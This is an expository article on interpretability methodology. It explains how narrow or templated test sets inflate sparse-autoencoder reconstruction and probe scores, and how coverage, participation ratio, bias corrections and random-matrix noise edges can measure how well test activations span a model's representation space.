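# How to tell whether interpretability test data cover a model's representation space

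## Reconstruction scores, probe scores and the spread of the test data

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns language models, which split text into short pieces called tokens and pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for that token, called an *activation*. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B, a later model from Alibaba. An activation is similar to a neuroscientist's record of the firing rates of a few hundred neurons at one moment.

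People can't interpret activations as raw numbers, so interpretability methods re-describe them, and researchers score the descriptions. A reconstruction score measures how closely a method can rebuild the original numbers from its description of them. A probe score measures how often a simple classifier correctly identifies a property from the activation. Both scores depend on how much the activations in the test set differ from one another. If the activations hardly differ, a method that has learned almost nothing can score very well.

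### The shape of a set of activations

An activation of d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions. The *representation space* of a layer is the set of all points the layer can produce, and any dataset covers only part of it. The *test distribution* is the set of inputs, and the activations they produce, on which a researcher scores a method. The *reference distribution* is a broad set of inputs, such as a large sample of ordinary web text, that stands in for the whole space.

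The *covariance matrix* summarises how a set of activations spreads out. With μ for the average activation and E for an average over the set, it is

S = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ]

The covariance matrix S is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of S are the *principal components*. PC1 is the direction along which the points vary most, PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to PC1, and so on. The variance along each component is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, form the *eigenvalue spectrum*. Their sum is the total variance, which equals tr(S), the sum of the diagonal entries. Statistics such as the participation ratio and the spectral slope summarize the spectrum in one number, but the calculations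 below use only the spectrum itself.

### How the scores work

The most common reconstruction method in this literature is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give its basic form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The code h usually has many more entries than x, but only a few of them are non-zero for any one input. Each entry corresponds to one learned direction, a column of W_D, which researchers call a feature. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the entries of h, which makes most of them zero. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces h with English prose. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and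 a second copy turns the description back into an activation.

Both methods report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), or its complement, the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²
FVU = 1 − FVE

Here x̄ is a mean activation. The denominator is the error of a system that outputs x̄ for every input. FVE is 1 when recovery is exact and 0 when the system does no better than that constant output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.6 to 0.8 for their trained systems.

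The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the quantity statisticians call R². Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, define it by comparing the model under study with a null model that always predicts the average of the data. On new data, the score falls below zero if the null model predicts better. A high FVE therefore shows that a method does better than always predicting the average, and how hard that is depends on the data.

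A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a review, from a model's activations. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation vector and w and b are learned, and predicts yes when the result is positive. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on small numbers of SAE features for 35 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they used 4,000 examples for training and measured accuracy on 1,000 test examples.

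Held-out examples guard against memorising single items, but they do not widen a narrow test set. Suppose a linear probe computes w·x + b, and the test activations vary along only ten directions. Adding to w any vector orthogonal to all ten shifts w·x by the same amount for every test example, and a change in b cancels the shift. Infinitely many probes therefore get the same accuracy on this test set, but they could disagree on activations that vary in other directions.

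### What a skewed spectrum does to the score

The simplest reconstruction keeps the first k principal components and throws the rest away:

x̂ = μ + Σ (vᵢ·(x − μ)) vᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k

where vᵢ is the i-th component, with length one. The error is whatever variance lay along the discarded directions, λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d. Dividing by the total gives

FVE = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

If a hundred eigenvalues are equal, ten components give an FVE of 10%. If λ₁ is instead 90 out of a total of 100, and the other ninety-nine eigenvalues share the remaining 10 equally, one component gives an FVE of 90% and nine more add less than one percentage point. A method with an FVE of 90% on such data therefore does no better than keeping one component, which stores a single number per activation.

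Real activations can be more lopsided than that. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a middle layer of GPT-2 and found about 97% of the variance along PC1. They call the rest the *content variance*. An SAE with 64 active features reconstructed it much better than 64 further principal components did, leaving 14% unexplained rather than 54%. But with PC1 rebuilt almost exactly in both cases, the SAE explains roughly 99.6% of the total variance and the principal components 98.3%. The 40-point gap in content variance becomes a difference of about 0.013 in FVU.

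### Which mean goes in the denominator

The formula for FVE does not specify which data the mean x̄ is computed from. The choice hardly matters when the test data come from the same population as the data used for the mean. Hawinkel and colleagues show that predicting the training mean instead of the true mean inflates the null model's expected error by a factor of (n + 1)/n, where n is the number of training observations. This inflation is negligible with millions of activations.

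It matters a great deal when the test prompts share a template. Sentences with the same frame and one changed word tend to produce activations that sit close together, some distance from the average of ordinary text. For any fixed point c,

E‖x − c‖² = V + ‖m − c‖²

where m is the mean of the test activations and V is their variance around it. Let V be 1 and let the squared distance from m to the global mean be 9. The spread of the test set around the global mean is then 10. A "method" that answers m for every prompt makes an error of 1. Against the global mean it scores 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Against the test set's own mean it scores 1 − 1/1, or 0%. It has identified the template and can't tell any two prompts apart. A method with twice that error, worse than the constant, would still score 80% by the global mean.

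Published conventions differ on exactly this point:

- Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, define FVE with the mean of the evaluation set, which gives the strict version.
- Delisle and Tan use the training mean.
- *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) subtracts no mean at all, and its authors state that their "explained variance" is really a fraction of squared length. A constant answer then earns credit for the whole distance between the test mean and zero.
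- *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations. A constant answer gets 0% under this rule, but a reconstruction that is wrong by the same vector every time loses no marks.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a describer trained on one model still works on fine-tuned versions of it. To make scores comparable across models, they computed one mean and one variance from the original model's activations on neutral prompts and used them throughout. This also changes what a score of zero means. On prompts from a fine-tuned model's special domain, a constant answer can score above zero whenever activations vary less than they do on the neutral prompts. An easy remedy under any scoring convention is to report the best constant answer's score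 beside the method's score.

### Three kinds of easy test set

A test set can contain thousands of prompts but very few different activations. In a standard language model, the activation at a token depends only on that token and those before it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that the activation at any position before the user's prompt is therefore the same whatever the user wrote. They measured how often the describer named a secret word that a fine-tuned model was hiding. At each of those early positions, testing more prompts meant describing the same vector repeatedly, and the success rates were close to 0% or 100%.

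Templates produce a milder form of this. To test subject–verb agreement, Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, with each word in singular and plural. If each choice of template or word added a fixed vector to the activation, the activations would vary along at most 9 + 79 + 39 = 127 directions. Real activations may not combine this way, so 127 is only an illustration. Delisle and Tan also used separate templates and words for selecting features and for testing them, which guards against memorised wording but does not add sentence types. The relevant count is the number of distinct contexts, because n distinct activations can vary along at most n − 1 directions.

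One direction can account for most of the variance in a model's activations on ordinary text, so adding more contexts does not correct the imbalance. Delisle and Tan found between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1) in the middle layers of ten language models. This was caused by massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens. Their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. Recomputing the score after removing PC1 reveals the problem.

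**Clusters shared with the training data.** Activations may fall into tight groups, one for each topic or sentence frame, with the same groups in the training and test sets. If differences between groups account for 80% of the total variance, a lookup table that returns the average of the nearest group will explain 80% of the variance, even if no test item appeared in training. In the limiting case, described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited width and one active feature per input could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly without revealing anything.

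Probes have the same weakness. For their task of recognising programming languages from source code, Karvonen and colleagues dropped the first 150 characters of each file, which they call a crude attempt to avoid licence headers. A probe that recognised a common header would have done well on any test file that contained it. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) took a related precaution when they plotted how a model represents days and months. They centred the activations within each carrier sentence, which removes the sentence's offset from the plot. For scoring, holding out whole groups is a stronger safeguard, because the test set then contains topics or frames absent from training.

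### Coverage

All of this suggests measuring the test set against something broader. Take the leading k principal components of the test activations, and let P be the matrix that projects onto them. Let S_ref be the covariance matrix of the reference distribution. Then

coverage = tr(P S_ref) / tr(S_ref)

Coverage is the variance of the broad reference data along the test set's directions, divided by the total variance of the reference data. It is the share of the reference data's variation that the test could have examined.

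The formula is a standard subspace-overlap calculation, applied here to test sets. Neuroscientists use it to check whether two sets of neural responses occupy the same directions. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics* reports that, in monkey premotor cortex, the six leading components of activity sorted by the outcome of the previous trial captured about 77% of the total variance in activity sorted by reaction time.

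Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, used the alignment index, a measure similar to coverage. They compared activity while monkeys prepared a reach with activity during the reach, and found that the top ten components of either period captured very little of the variance in the other. The alignment index divides the captured variance by the most that any ten directions could have captured, whereas coverage divides it by the total variance.

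A small example shows why the total reference variance is the right denominator for test sets. If the reference data vary equally along 100 directions and the test data vary along 10 of them, coverage is 10/100, or 10%. The alignment index is still 1, its maximum, because no other 10 directions would capture more of the reference variance. A method that reconstructs the data perfectly along those 10 directions and returns the mean along the other 90 would score 100% on the test set and 10% on the reference set. Checking that test inputs look like ordinary inputs will not catch this, because the test data vary only in directions in which the reference data also vary.

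Coverage can also mislead, partly because it depends on the choice of k. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* notes that the alignment index trivially reaches 1 when k equals the number of recorded neurons, and coverage does the same when k reaches d. A researcher should fix k by a rule chosen in advance, for instance the number of components that hold 95% of the test variance. Coverage also depends mostly on the few components that dominate the reference variance. In GPT-2, a test set that varied only along PC1 would get a coverage of about 97%, so coverage should also be computed on the content variance. Finally, coverage cannot detect the offset that produced the spurious 90% above, because a covariance matrix does not depend on the mean of the data.

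Low-dimensional data are not a problem if the claim is equally narrow. In the premotor study, six dimensions held more than 85% of the variance in the averaged activity of nearly a thousand neurons. The study attributes this partly to the averaging, and partly to highly trained animals, a small set of stimuli and tightly controlled conditions. The six dimensions are a useful account of that task.

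The same goes for *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose SAE was trained and tested on activations from aircraft images and reached an explained variance of 0.9978. If no single direction accounts for most of that score, the score is good evidence about aircraft images. To support a claim about everything the vision model represents, the test set would have to cover a reference set that includes much more than aircraft.

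## Participation ratio, effective rank and spectral slope

Coverage compares a test set with a reference set. A researcher who has only the test activations can still measure how many directions they use, and how evenly, from their eigenvalue spectrum. Papers usually reduce this spectrum to a single number, but the common measures can differ by a factor of several hundred on the same data.

### Three summaries of one spectrum

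Divide each eigenvalue by the total variance to get its share, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d). The *participation ratio* (PR) is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ²

If D of the shares are equal and the rest are zero, PR is D. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe PR as a softer version of the rank, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. One extra tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes PR.

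The *effective rank* is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Rank, effective rank and PR are all averages of 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is direction i's share of the variance and each direction is weighted by that share. The rank is the arithmetic mean, Σ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ), the effective rank is the geometric mean, and PR is the harmonic mean. Directions with small shares have large values of 1/pᵢ, which affect the arithmetic mean most and the harmonic mean least. PR therefore never exceeds the effective rank, which never exceeds the rank.

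The *spectral slope*, α, describes how quickly the eigenvalues decrease with rank. It applies when the nth eigenvalue, λₙ, is proportional to n^(−α), so that doubling n divides the eigenvalue by 2^α. Researchers usually estimate α by fitting a straight line to log λₙ against log n. In an unweighted fit over ranks 1 to 1,000, 900 of the points lie beyond rank 100. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the small eigenvalues, whereas the participation ratio (PR) depends mostly on the few largest.

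### The same spectra under each summary

The table applies the formulas to constructed spectra. It has two columns for effective rank because some papers normalise the eigenvalues and others normalise the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues.

| Spectrum | PR | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) |
|---|---|---|---|
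| 1,000 equal eigenvalues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Power law over 1,000 directions, α = 0.5 | 510 | 787 | 959 |
| Power law over 1,000 directions, α = 1 | 34 | 180 | 787 |
| Power law over 1,000 directions, α = 2 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 180 |
| 99% spread over 10 directions, 1% over 990 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 199 |
| 97% on PC1, 3% spread over 767 directions | 1.06 | 1.40 | 390 |
| The same, with PC1 removed | 767 | 767 | 767 |

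Taking square roots shrinks the ratio between large and small eigenvalues, so the singular-value version of effective rank gives low-variance directions far more weight. At α = 2, the effective rank is 5.1 when computed from eigenvalues and 180 when computed from singular values. An effective rank reported without its convention is therefore nearly useless for comparing papers.

The row with 97% of the variance on PC1 imitates the GPT-2 layer that Delisle and Tan measured, although real content variance is not spread evenly. PC1 almost entirely determines PR in this case, because PR cannot exceed 1/p₁², where p₁ is PC1's share of the variance. In all ten language models they measured, PC1 held enough of the middle-layer variance to keep PR below about 2. Such a PR correctly describes the variance but gives no information about the content.

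The slope has the opposite weakness, because a single outlier at rank 1 has little influence on it. A least-squares line through all 768 points of the same spectrum is nearly flat, with α ≈ 0.08. PR therefore suggests one direction, while α suggests hundreds of roughly equal ones. Neither shows the spectrum's actual shape, which requires a plot.

PR also depends on the width of the layer. For α = 1, extending the power law from 1,000 to 10,000 directions raises PR from 34 to 58. For α = 0.5 it rises from 510 to about 4,030, and for α = 2 it stays at 2.5. A wider model can therefore have a higher PR with the same slope.

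People often read PR as the number of components worth keeping. Chun and colleagues say that this many leading components typically explain 70–80% of the variance, while *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets* (Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi, 2024) gives 80–90%. Both cite the same 2017 work by Gao and colleagues. In the constructed spectra, the share explained by that many components varies more widely. The first 510 components hold 71% of the variance at α = 0.5, the first 34 hold 55% at α = 1, and the first component of the GPT-2-like spectrum holds 97%. PR therefore does not determine the score of a k-component reconstruction.

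### Why small samples look low-dimensional

All these values assume the true covariance matrix is known. In practice, a researcher estimates it from n activations, and small samples make data look lower-dimensional than they are.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent Gaussian activations with mean zero and covariance S, and let Ŝ = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ be the sample covariance. The measured PR is tr(Ŝ)² / tr(Ŝ²). The numerator causes little trouble, because tr(Ŝ) is just the average squared length of the activations. The denominator is a sum over pairs:

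tr(Ŝ²) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)²

For two different activations, the expected value of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² is tr(S²), the quantity that the formula is meant to estimate. But n of the n² pairs match an activation with itself. For these the expected value is tr(S)² + 2 tr(S²), which is much larger when the data have many dimensions. Adding up both kinds gives

E tr(Ŝ²) = (1 + 1/n) tr(S²) + tr(S)²/n

and dividing by tr(S)² gives, to a good approximation,

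1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR_true + 1/n

For activations of similar length, 1/PR is roughly the average squared cosine of the angle between two of them. Independent activations in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so their squared cosines are tiny. The average also includes each activation paired with itself, where the cosine is 1, and these pairs contribute the extra 1/n.

Isotropic data (equal variance in every direction) in 4,096 dimensions have a true participation ratio (PR) of 4,096, but 200 samples give a measured PR of about 1/(1/4,096 + 1/200) = 191. Sampling spreads the equal eigenvalues over a range described by the Marchenko–Pastur law, but the PR formula needs only their sum and sum of squares. With the same 200 samples, a true PR of 1,000 gives a measured PR of about 167, and a true PR of 50 gives 40. The measured PR is at most about 9% too low when the number of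 samples is at least ten times the true PR, but it is less than half the true PR when the true PR is larger than the number of samples.

Solving the formula for PR_true gives an estimate that is sensitive to small errors in the measured PR. With n = 200, a measured PR of 188 implies a true PR of about 3,100, while 194 implies about 6,500. Small departures from the formula's assumptions can shift the measured PR by that much.

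The most important assumption is that the activations have similar lengths. Chun and colleagues derive a more general version in which 1/n becomes 1/(nψ), where

ψ = (average squared length)² / (average fourth power of length)

If one activation in a hundred is ten times as long as the others, ψ is about 0.04, and PR computed from 10,000 activations has the same bias as PR computed from 390 activations of equal length. This version still assumes that the true PR is large, so it does not apply to raw GPT-2 activations, whose unusually long vectors all point in roughly the same direction.

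Neuroscientists face a second shortage, because they record only some of the neurons in a brain area. With m recorded neurons, Chun and colleagues find

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR_true + 1/n + 1/m

The formula is analogous to the law for electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance dominates. For 200 images, 100 neurons and a true participation ratio of 50, it predicts a measured ratio of about 29.

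### Removing the bias

Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out the self-pairs instead of estimating how much they add. Arrange the activations in a table Φ with one row per input and one column per neuron, so that Φ_iα is the response of neuron α to input i. Leaving the mean aside for a moment, the two halves of PR are averages of products of four entries:

numerator: the average of Φ_iα² Φ_jβ²
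denominator: the average of Φ_iα Φ_jα Φ_iβ Φ_jβ

The ordinary calculation averages over all i, j, α and β, including cases where i = j or α = β. The corrected calculation follows.

1. To correct for sampled inputs, average only over products in which i and j are different inputs. Two independently drawn inputs carry no shared sampling error, so each average has the right expected value.
2. To correct for sampled neurons, average only over products in which α and β are different neurons. A researcher who can read every unit in a layer can skip this step.
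3. To handle the mean, expand the centred formula into three terms and estimate each from distinct inputs. One of the terms involves four different inputs, so the method needs at least four.
4. Divide the corrected numerator by the corrected denominator.

These sums can be computed without looping over every combination of indices. The sum over i ≠ j equals the full sum minus the sum over i = j, and similar but longer identities cover three and four indices. The amount of computation therefore grows with the size of the data at the same rate as for ordinary PR. Users must supply raw activations, as the instructions for the accompanying software package prominently note on its PyPI page, *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*. Subtracting the sample mean beforehand makes every row depend on every other row, which breaks the correction.

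The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio is still biased. Chun and colleagues show that this bias is usually small, and that its leading term vanishes for sufficiently symmetrical data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere.

In the isotropic example, 200 activations form 19,900 distinct pairs. The squared dot products vary a lot from pair to pair, but their average is accurate to about 1%, so the corrected PR should be within about 1% of 4,096. Two hundred inputs are therefore enough to show that thousands of directions exist, though too few to identify them.

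Measurement noise adds directions of its own. If an experimenter shows the same inputs twice, the correction takes one factor in each neuron's product from the first showing and the other from the second:

Φ⁽¹⁾_iα Φ⁽²⁾_jα Φ⁽¹⁾_kβ Φ⁽²⁾_lβ

Mean-zero noise that is independent between the two showings then averages out. Slow drift that affects both showings does not, as Chun and colleagues point out. Noise that several neurons share within one showing is also a problem, because the denominator multiplies two neurons' responses to the same input in the same showing. These problems do not arise for a language model run deterministically, because it gives identical activations each time it receives the same input.

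### Tests of the correction

Chun and colleagues first used synthetic data with a known dimensionality. They drew inputs and neurons from a 50-dimensional Gaussian, added noise with variance 0.2, and varied either the number of inputs (with 100 neurons) or the number of neurons (with 200 inputs). The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of input and neuron counts, with a slight bias at very small samples, while the uncorrected estimate was well below 50.

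The true value is unknown for brain data, so they tested stability instead. They drew random subsets from four datasets recorded while animals or people viewed natural images: mouse primary visual cortex, two areas of macaque visual cortex (V4 and inferotemporal cortex, IT) and human IT. They repeated this 50 to 500 times, depending on the dataset. The fully corrected estimate changed least with sample size in all four. The estimate corrected only for inputs was stable as the number of images changed but varied with the number of neurons. Stability is weaker evidence than recovering a known value, because an estimate can be stable but wrong. The synthetic test partly compensates for this.

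The language-model test used Llama 3 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages, taking the 4,096 activation values at the last token of each sentence. Nearly all of the correction came from adjusting for the sampling of inputs. Adjusting for the sampling of neurons made almost no difference, as expected when every unit is visible. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected PR was far too low. It still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as the corrected PR did, but it hid finer differences between layers. Uncorrected PR can therefore be good enough for ranking layers on the same small dataset, even when its absolute value is far too low to use.

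All of these corrections estimate properties of the distribution that supplied the inputs. Fifty random English sentences can represent a larger collection of similar sentences, but no correction will reveal directions that only source code uses.

When a sample has the wrong mix of inputs, Chun and colleagues propose weighting each input by how common it should be, divided by how common it is in the sample. This corrects for topics with too few examples, but only if the sample contains at least some.

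The correction also fails for template prompts, because the inputs are not independent draws. Suppose 200 prompts consist of 20 templates with ten variants each, and the variants of a template produce nearly identical activations. Each prompt is paired with 199 others, nine of which share its template and have a cosine close to 1 with it. Those pairs alone limit the corrected PR to about 199/9, or 22, however different the templates are. To estimate the dimensionality of a wider population of templates, a researcher would have to exclude same-template pairs as well as self-pairs.

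### A rank estimated from 200 prompts

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a trait such as formality. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) claim that many different steering vectors have the same effect, because most directions in activation space have no influence on the output. As part of their argument, they estimated how many such directions there are by collecting activations for 200 prompts at three layers of two models and counting the singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01. They call this count the effective rank, but it is different from the entropy measure defined above.

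The paper defines the null-space fraction, the share of inert directions, as (d − rank)/d. All six fractions it reports instead equal 1 − rank/1,000, as if both models had 1,000 dimensions.

| Model | d | Counts at three layers | Printed fractions | Fractions from the formula | Lowest possible with 200 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 57, 59, 63 | 0.943, 0.941, 0.937 | 0.986, 0.986, 0.985 | 0.951 |
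| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2,048 | 139, 127, 116 | 0.861, 0.873, 0.884 | 0.932, 0.938, 0.943 | 0.902 |

The corrected fractions are higher, but this doesn't help the paper's case much. If each prompt supplies one activation, as in the paper's problem setup, 200 prompts yield at most 200 non-zero singular values. The formula would then give at least 95% inert directions for Llama and 90% for Qwen (last column), even if the activations were isotropic noise.

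The counts fall below 200, so the variance in these prompts is concentrated to some degree. It is hard to tell how much, because the threshold of 0.01 is absolute. Doubling every activation would quadruple the singular values and push more of them above the threshold, so the difference between 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen may partly reflect the scale of the two models' activations.

A direction along which the activations from 200 prompts do not vary may still affect the output. Directions that have no effect on the output belong to the null space of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that links small changes in the activation to changes in the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether this null space coincides with the space in which their prompts do not vary.

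Another of their experiments suggests that the two differ. They added a random vector, at right angles to the steering vector and of the same length, and measured the change in the model's raw scores for the next token. The random vector changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. It should have had little effect if over 90% of directions were inert.

The paper stresses that this change was smaller than the change from swapping the steering vector for a random vector, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. But a swap covers about √2 times the distance of an addition, so a model equally sensitive in every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are close to that, from 0.67 to 0.73. Steering vectors may still be non-unique, since the paper's text classifiers found small differences between outputs, but the 200-prompt rank adds little support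 for this.

### Equal counts, different directions

The participation ratio (PR) does not depend on the eigenvectors, so two test sets that each vary equally along ten directions both have a PR of 10, even if the two sets vary along entirely different directions.

Giaffar and colleagues extend PR to pairs of datasets with the *effective number of shared dimensions* (ENSD). Scale each covariance matrix by its trace, so that its eigenvalues sum to one, and write the results as C_X and C_Y. Then

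ENSD = PR_X · PR_Y · tr(C_X C_Y)

Written out with the shares pᵢ and qⱼ of the two datasets,

tr(C_X C_Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ wᵢⱼ²

where wᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the ith component of one dataset and the jth component of the other. Identical datasets have an ENSD equal to their PR, and datasets in orthogonal subspaces have an ENSD of zero. The two tables must have one dimension in common. For two test sets from the same layer, that dimension is the layer's units, so the sets can contain different numbers of prompts.

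In the paper's synthetic examples, ENSD depended on how much variance the shared directions held, whereas canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, only counted them. When two ten-dimensional datasets shared all ten directions, CCA always gave 10, while ENSD gave 10 for flat spectra and 3.4 for decaying ones. When they shared five, CCA always gave 5, while ENSD gave 5 for flat spectra, 3.1 if the shared directions had the most variance, and 0.1 if they had the least.

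The last pair of numbers matters for test data because two datasets may overlap in five directions and still share almost no variance. Most reconstruction scores measure variance.

In the earlier coverage example, with ten test directions out of 100, ENSD is 10, and dividing it by the reference PR gives the coverage. This ratio differs from the coverage when the spectra are uneven, because ENSD weights each direction by its variance in both datasets. ENSD can exceed the smaller of the two PRs. Its upper limit is √(PR_X · PR_Y), and dividing ENSD by that limit gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score for neural networks.

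A dominant first component distorts this measure too. Suppose two datasets share a PC1 that holds 97% of the variance in each, but the rest of their variance lies in completely separate directions. CKA will be above 0.999 and ENSD about 1.06, the same as if the datasets were identical. For language models, the calculation needs repeating on the content variance.

Small samples affect ENSD mainly through its two PR factors. When the datasets come from independent inputs, the cross term tr(C_X C_Y) contains no self-pairs, because it compares each activation in one set only with activations in the other. Using corrected PRs in the formula should therefore remove most of the bias. Recording few neurons causes further problems, and Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) developed a denoising method to address them for similarity measures in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited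 Neurons*.

### Curved surfaces in many linear dimensions

PR, effective rank and α all count straight directions. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish two meanings of dimension that are easy to confuse when using these measures. The *intrinsic dimension* is the smallest number of continuous variables that can specify a point in the data. The *embedding dimension*, or linear dimension, is the number of straight directions the data occupy. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, since an angle specifies any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if the ring is flat and can be much higher if the ring is warped.

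There is no limit to how far the two can diverge. Let an angle θ run evenly round the circle, and let the activation be

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ)

The 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/2, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both exactly 100, even though the single number θ determines the whole activation.

Brain recordings provide milder examples. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings of head-direction cells in mice, where the activity formed a twisted ring that occupied far more than one linear dimension. Activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of navigating mice had an intrinsic dimension of about three and a much larger linear dimension. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, discusses recordings of more than a hundred grid cells in rats, whose activity lay on the two-dimensional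 surface of a doughnut within about six linear dimensions. Perich argues that two, three and six are all valid counts of the activity's dimensions, and that relying on any single definition can mislead.

Because of this gap, test data can have a high PR without being varied. Prompts that differ in only one property, such as the time of day mentioned in a sentence, could in principle trace out a curve like the one above and reach a PR of 100. A method that keeps ten principal components would have an FVE of only 10% on these prompts. A flexible method that stores only the time of day could score 100%, but that score would be no evidence that it captures any other property. A low PR is still a warning that a simple linear method may score well.

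Estimating the intrinsic dimension directly would help if the estimates were reliable. Chun and colleagues apply their corrected PR inside small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. On synthetic data with moderate noise, the estimate approached the true value as the neighbourhoods shrank, whereas TwoNN, a standard estimator based on each point's two nearest neighbours, gave values that were much too high. On recordings from macaque visual cortex, the new estimate was again far below TwoNN's. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural-network representations. Researchers who write their own prompts can instead make a cruder check by listing what varies independently from one prompt to the next.

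## Random-matrix models of what noise alone would produce

The corrected participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of activations uses, but it does not identify them. A researcher still has to decide which components of the spectrum reflect the model and which come from sampling noise. Random-matrix theory predicts the spectrum that noise alone would produce, so only components outside it need another explanation.

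### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose each of n activations consists of d independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². All d eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix equal σ², but the sample eigenvalues differ because PC1 is the direction that happened to vary most in this sample, and a high-dimensional space has many candidate directions.

Marchenko and Pastur worked out the resulting spread in 1967. Let c = d/n. If n and d both grow while c stays fixed, the sample eigenvalues fill the interval from λ₋ to λ₊, where

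λ± = σ²(1 ± √c)²

and their density inside it is

f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ)

The upper end, λ₊, is the *noise edge*, and the mass of eigenvalues below it is called the bulk.

For 2,000 noise activations of 1,000 numbers each, with σ² = 1, c is 0.5 and the eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91. The largest is 34 times the smallest, although the true variances are all the same. This spread inflates reconstruction scores. The top 100 components give an FVE of about 24% on the activations used to find them but 10% on fresh noise, which is what any 100 of 1,000 equivalent directions would give.

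When there are fewer activations than dimensions, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are zero and the others are large. Venkatesh and Kurapath's Llama sample has 200 activations with 4,096 dimensions each. For a sample of that size, isotropic noise would produce non-zero eigenvalues between about 12σ² and 31σ².

### How strong a real direction must be

In the *spiked model*, a few directions have extra variance on top of noise that is equal in every direction. According to *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations* (Dobriban, 2016), when the noise variance is 1, such a direction's sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if the extra variance exceeds √c. The direction's total variance must therefore exceed 1 + √c, which is 1.71 in the example. If the direction is weaker, the top sample eigenvalue sits at the noise edge, as it would if the direction were absent.

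Above the threshold, a direction with true variance ℓ has a sample eigenvalue near

ℓ · (1 + c/(ℓ − 1))

Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, gives this formula together with the squared cosine of the angle between the sample component and the true direction:

(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1))

For c = 0.5 they give the following values.

| True variance | Sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine with the true direction |
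|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | hidden, at most 2.91 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 10.56 | 0.94 |

A component can have a variance above the noise edge and still point well away from the direction that produced it. At a true variance of 3, the angle between them is about 33 degrees. The coverage calculation projects the reference data onto sample components, so this error carries over into the result.

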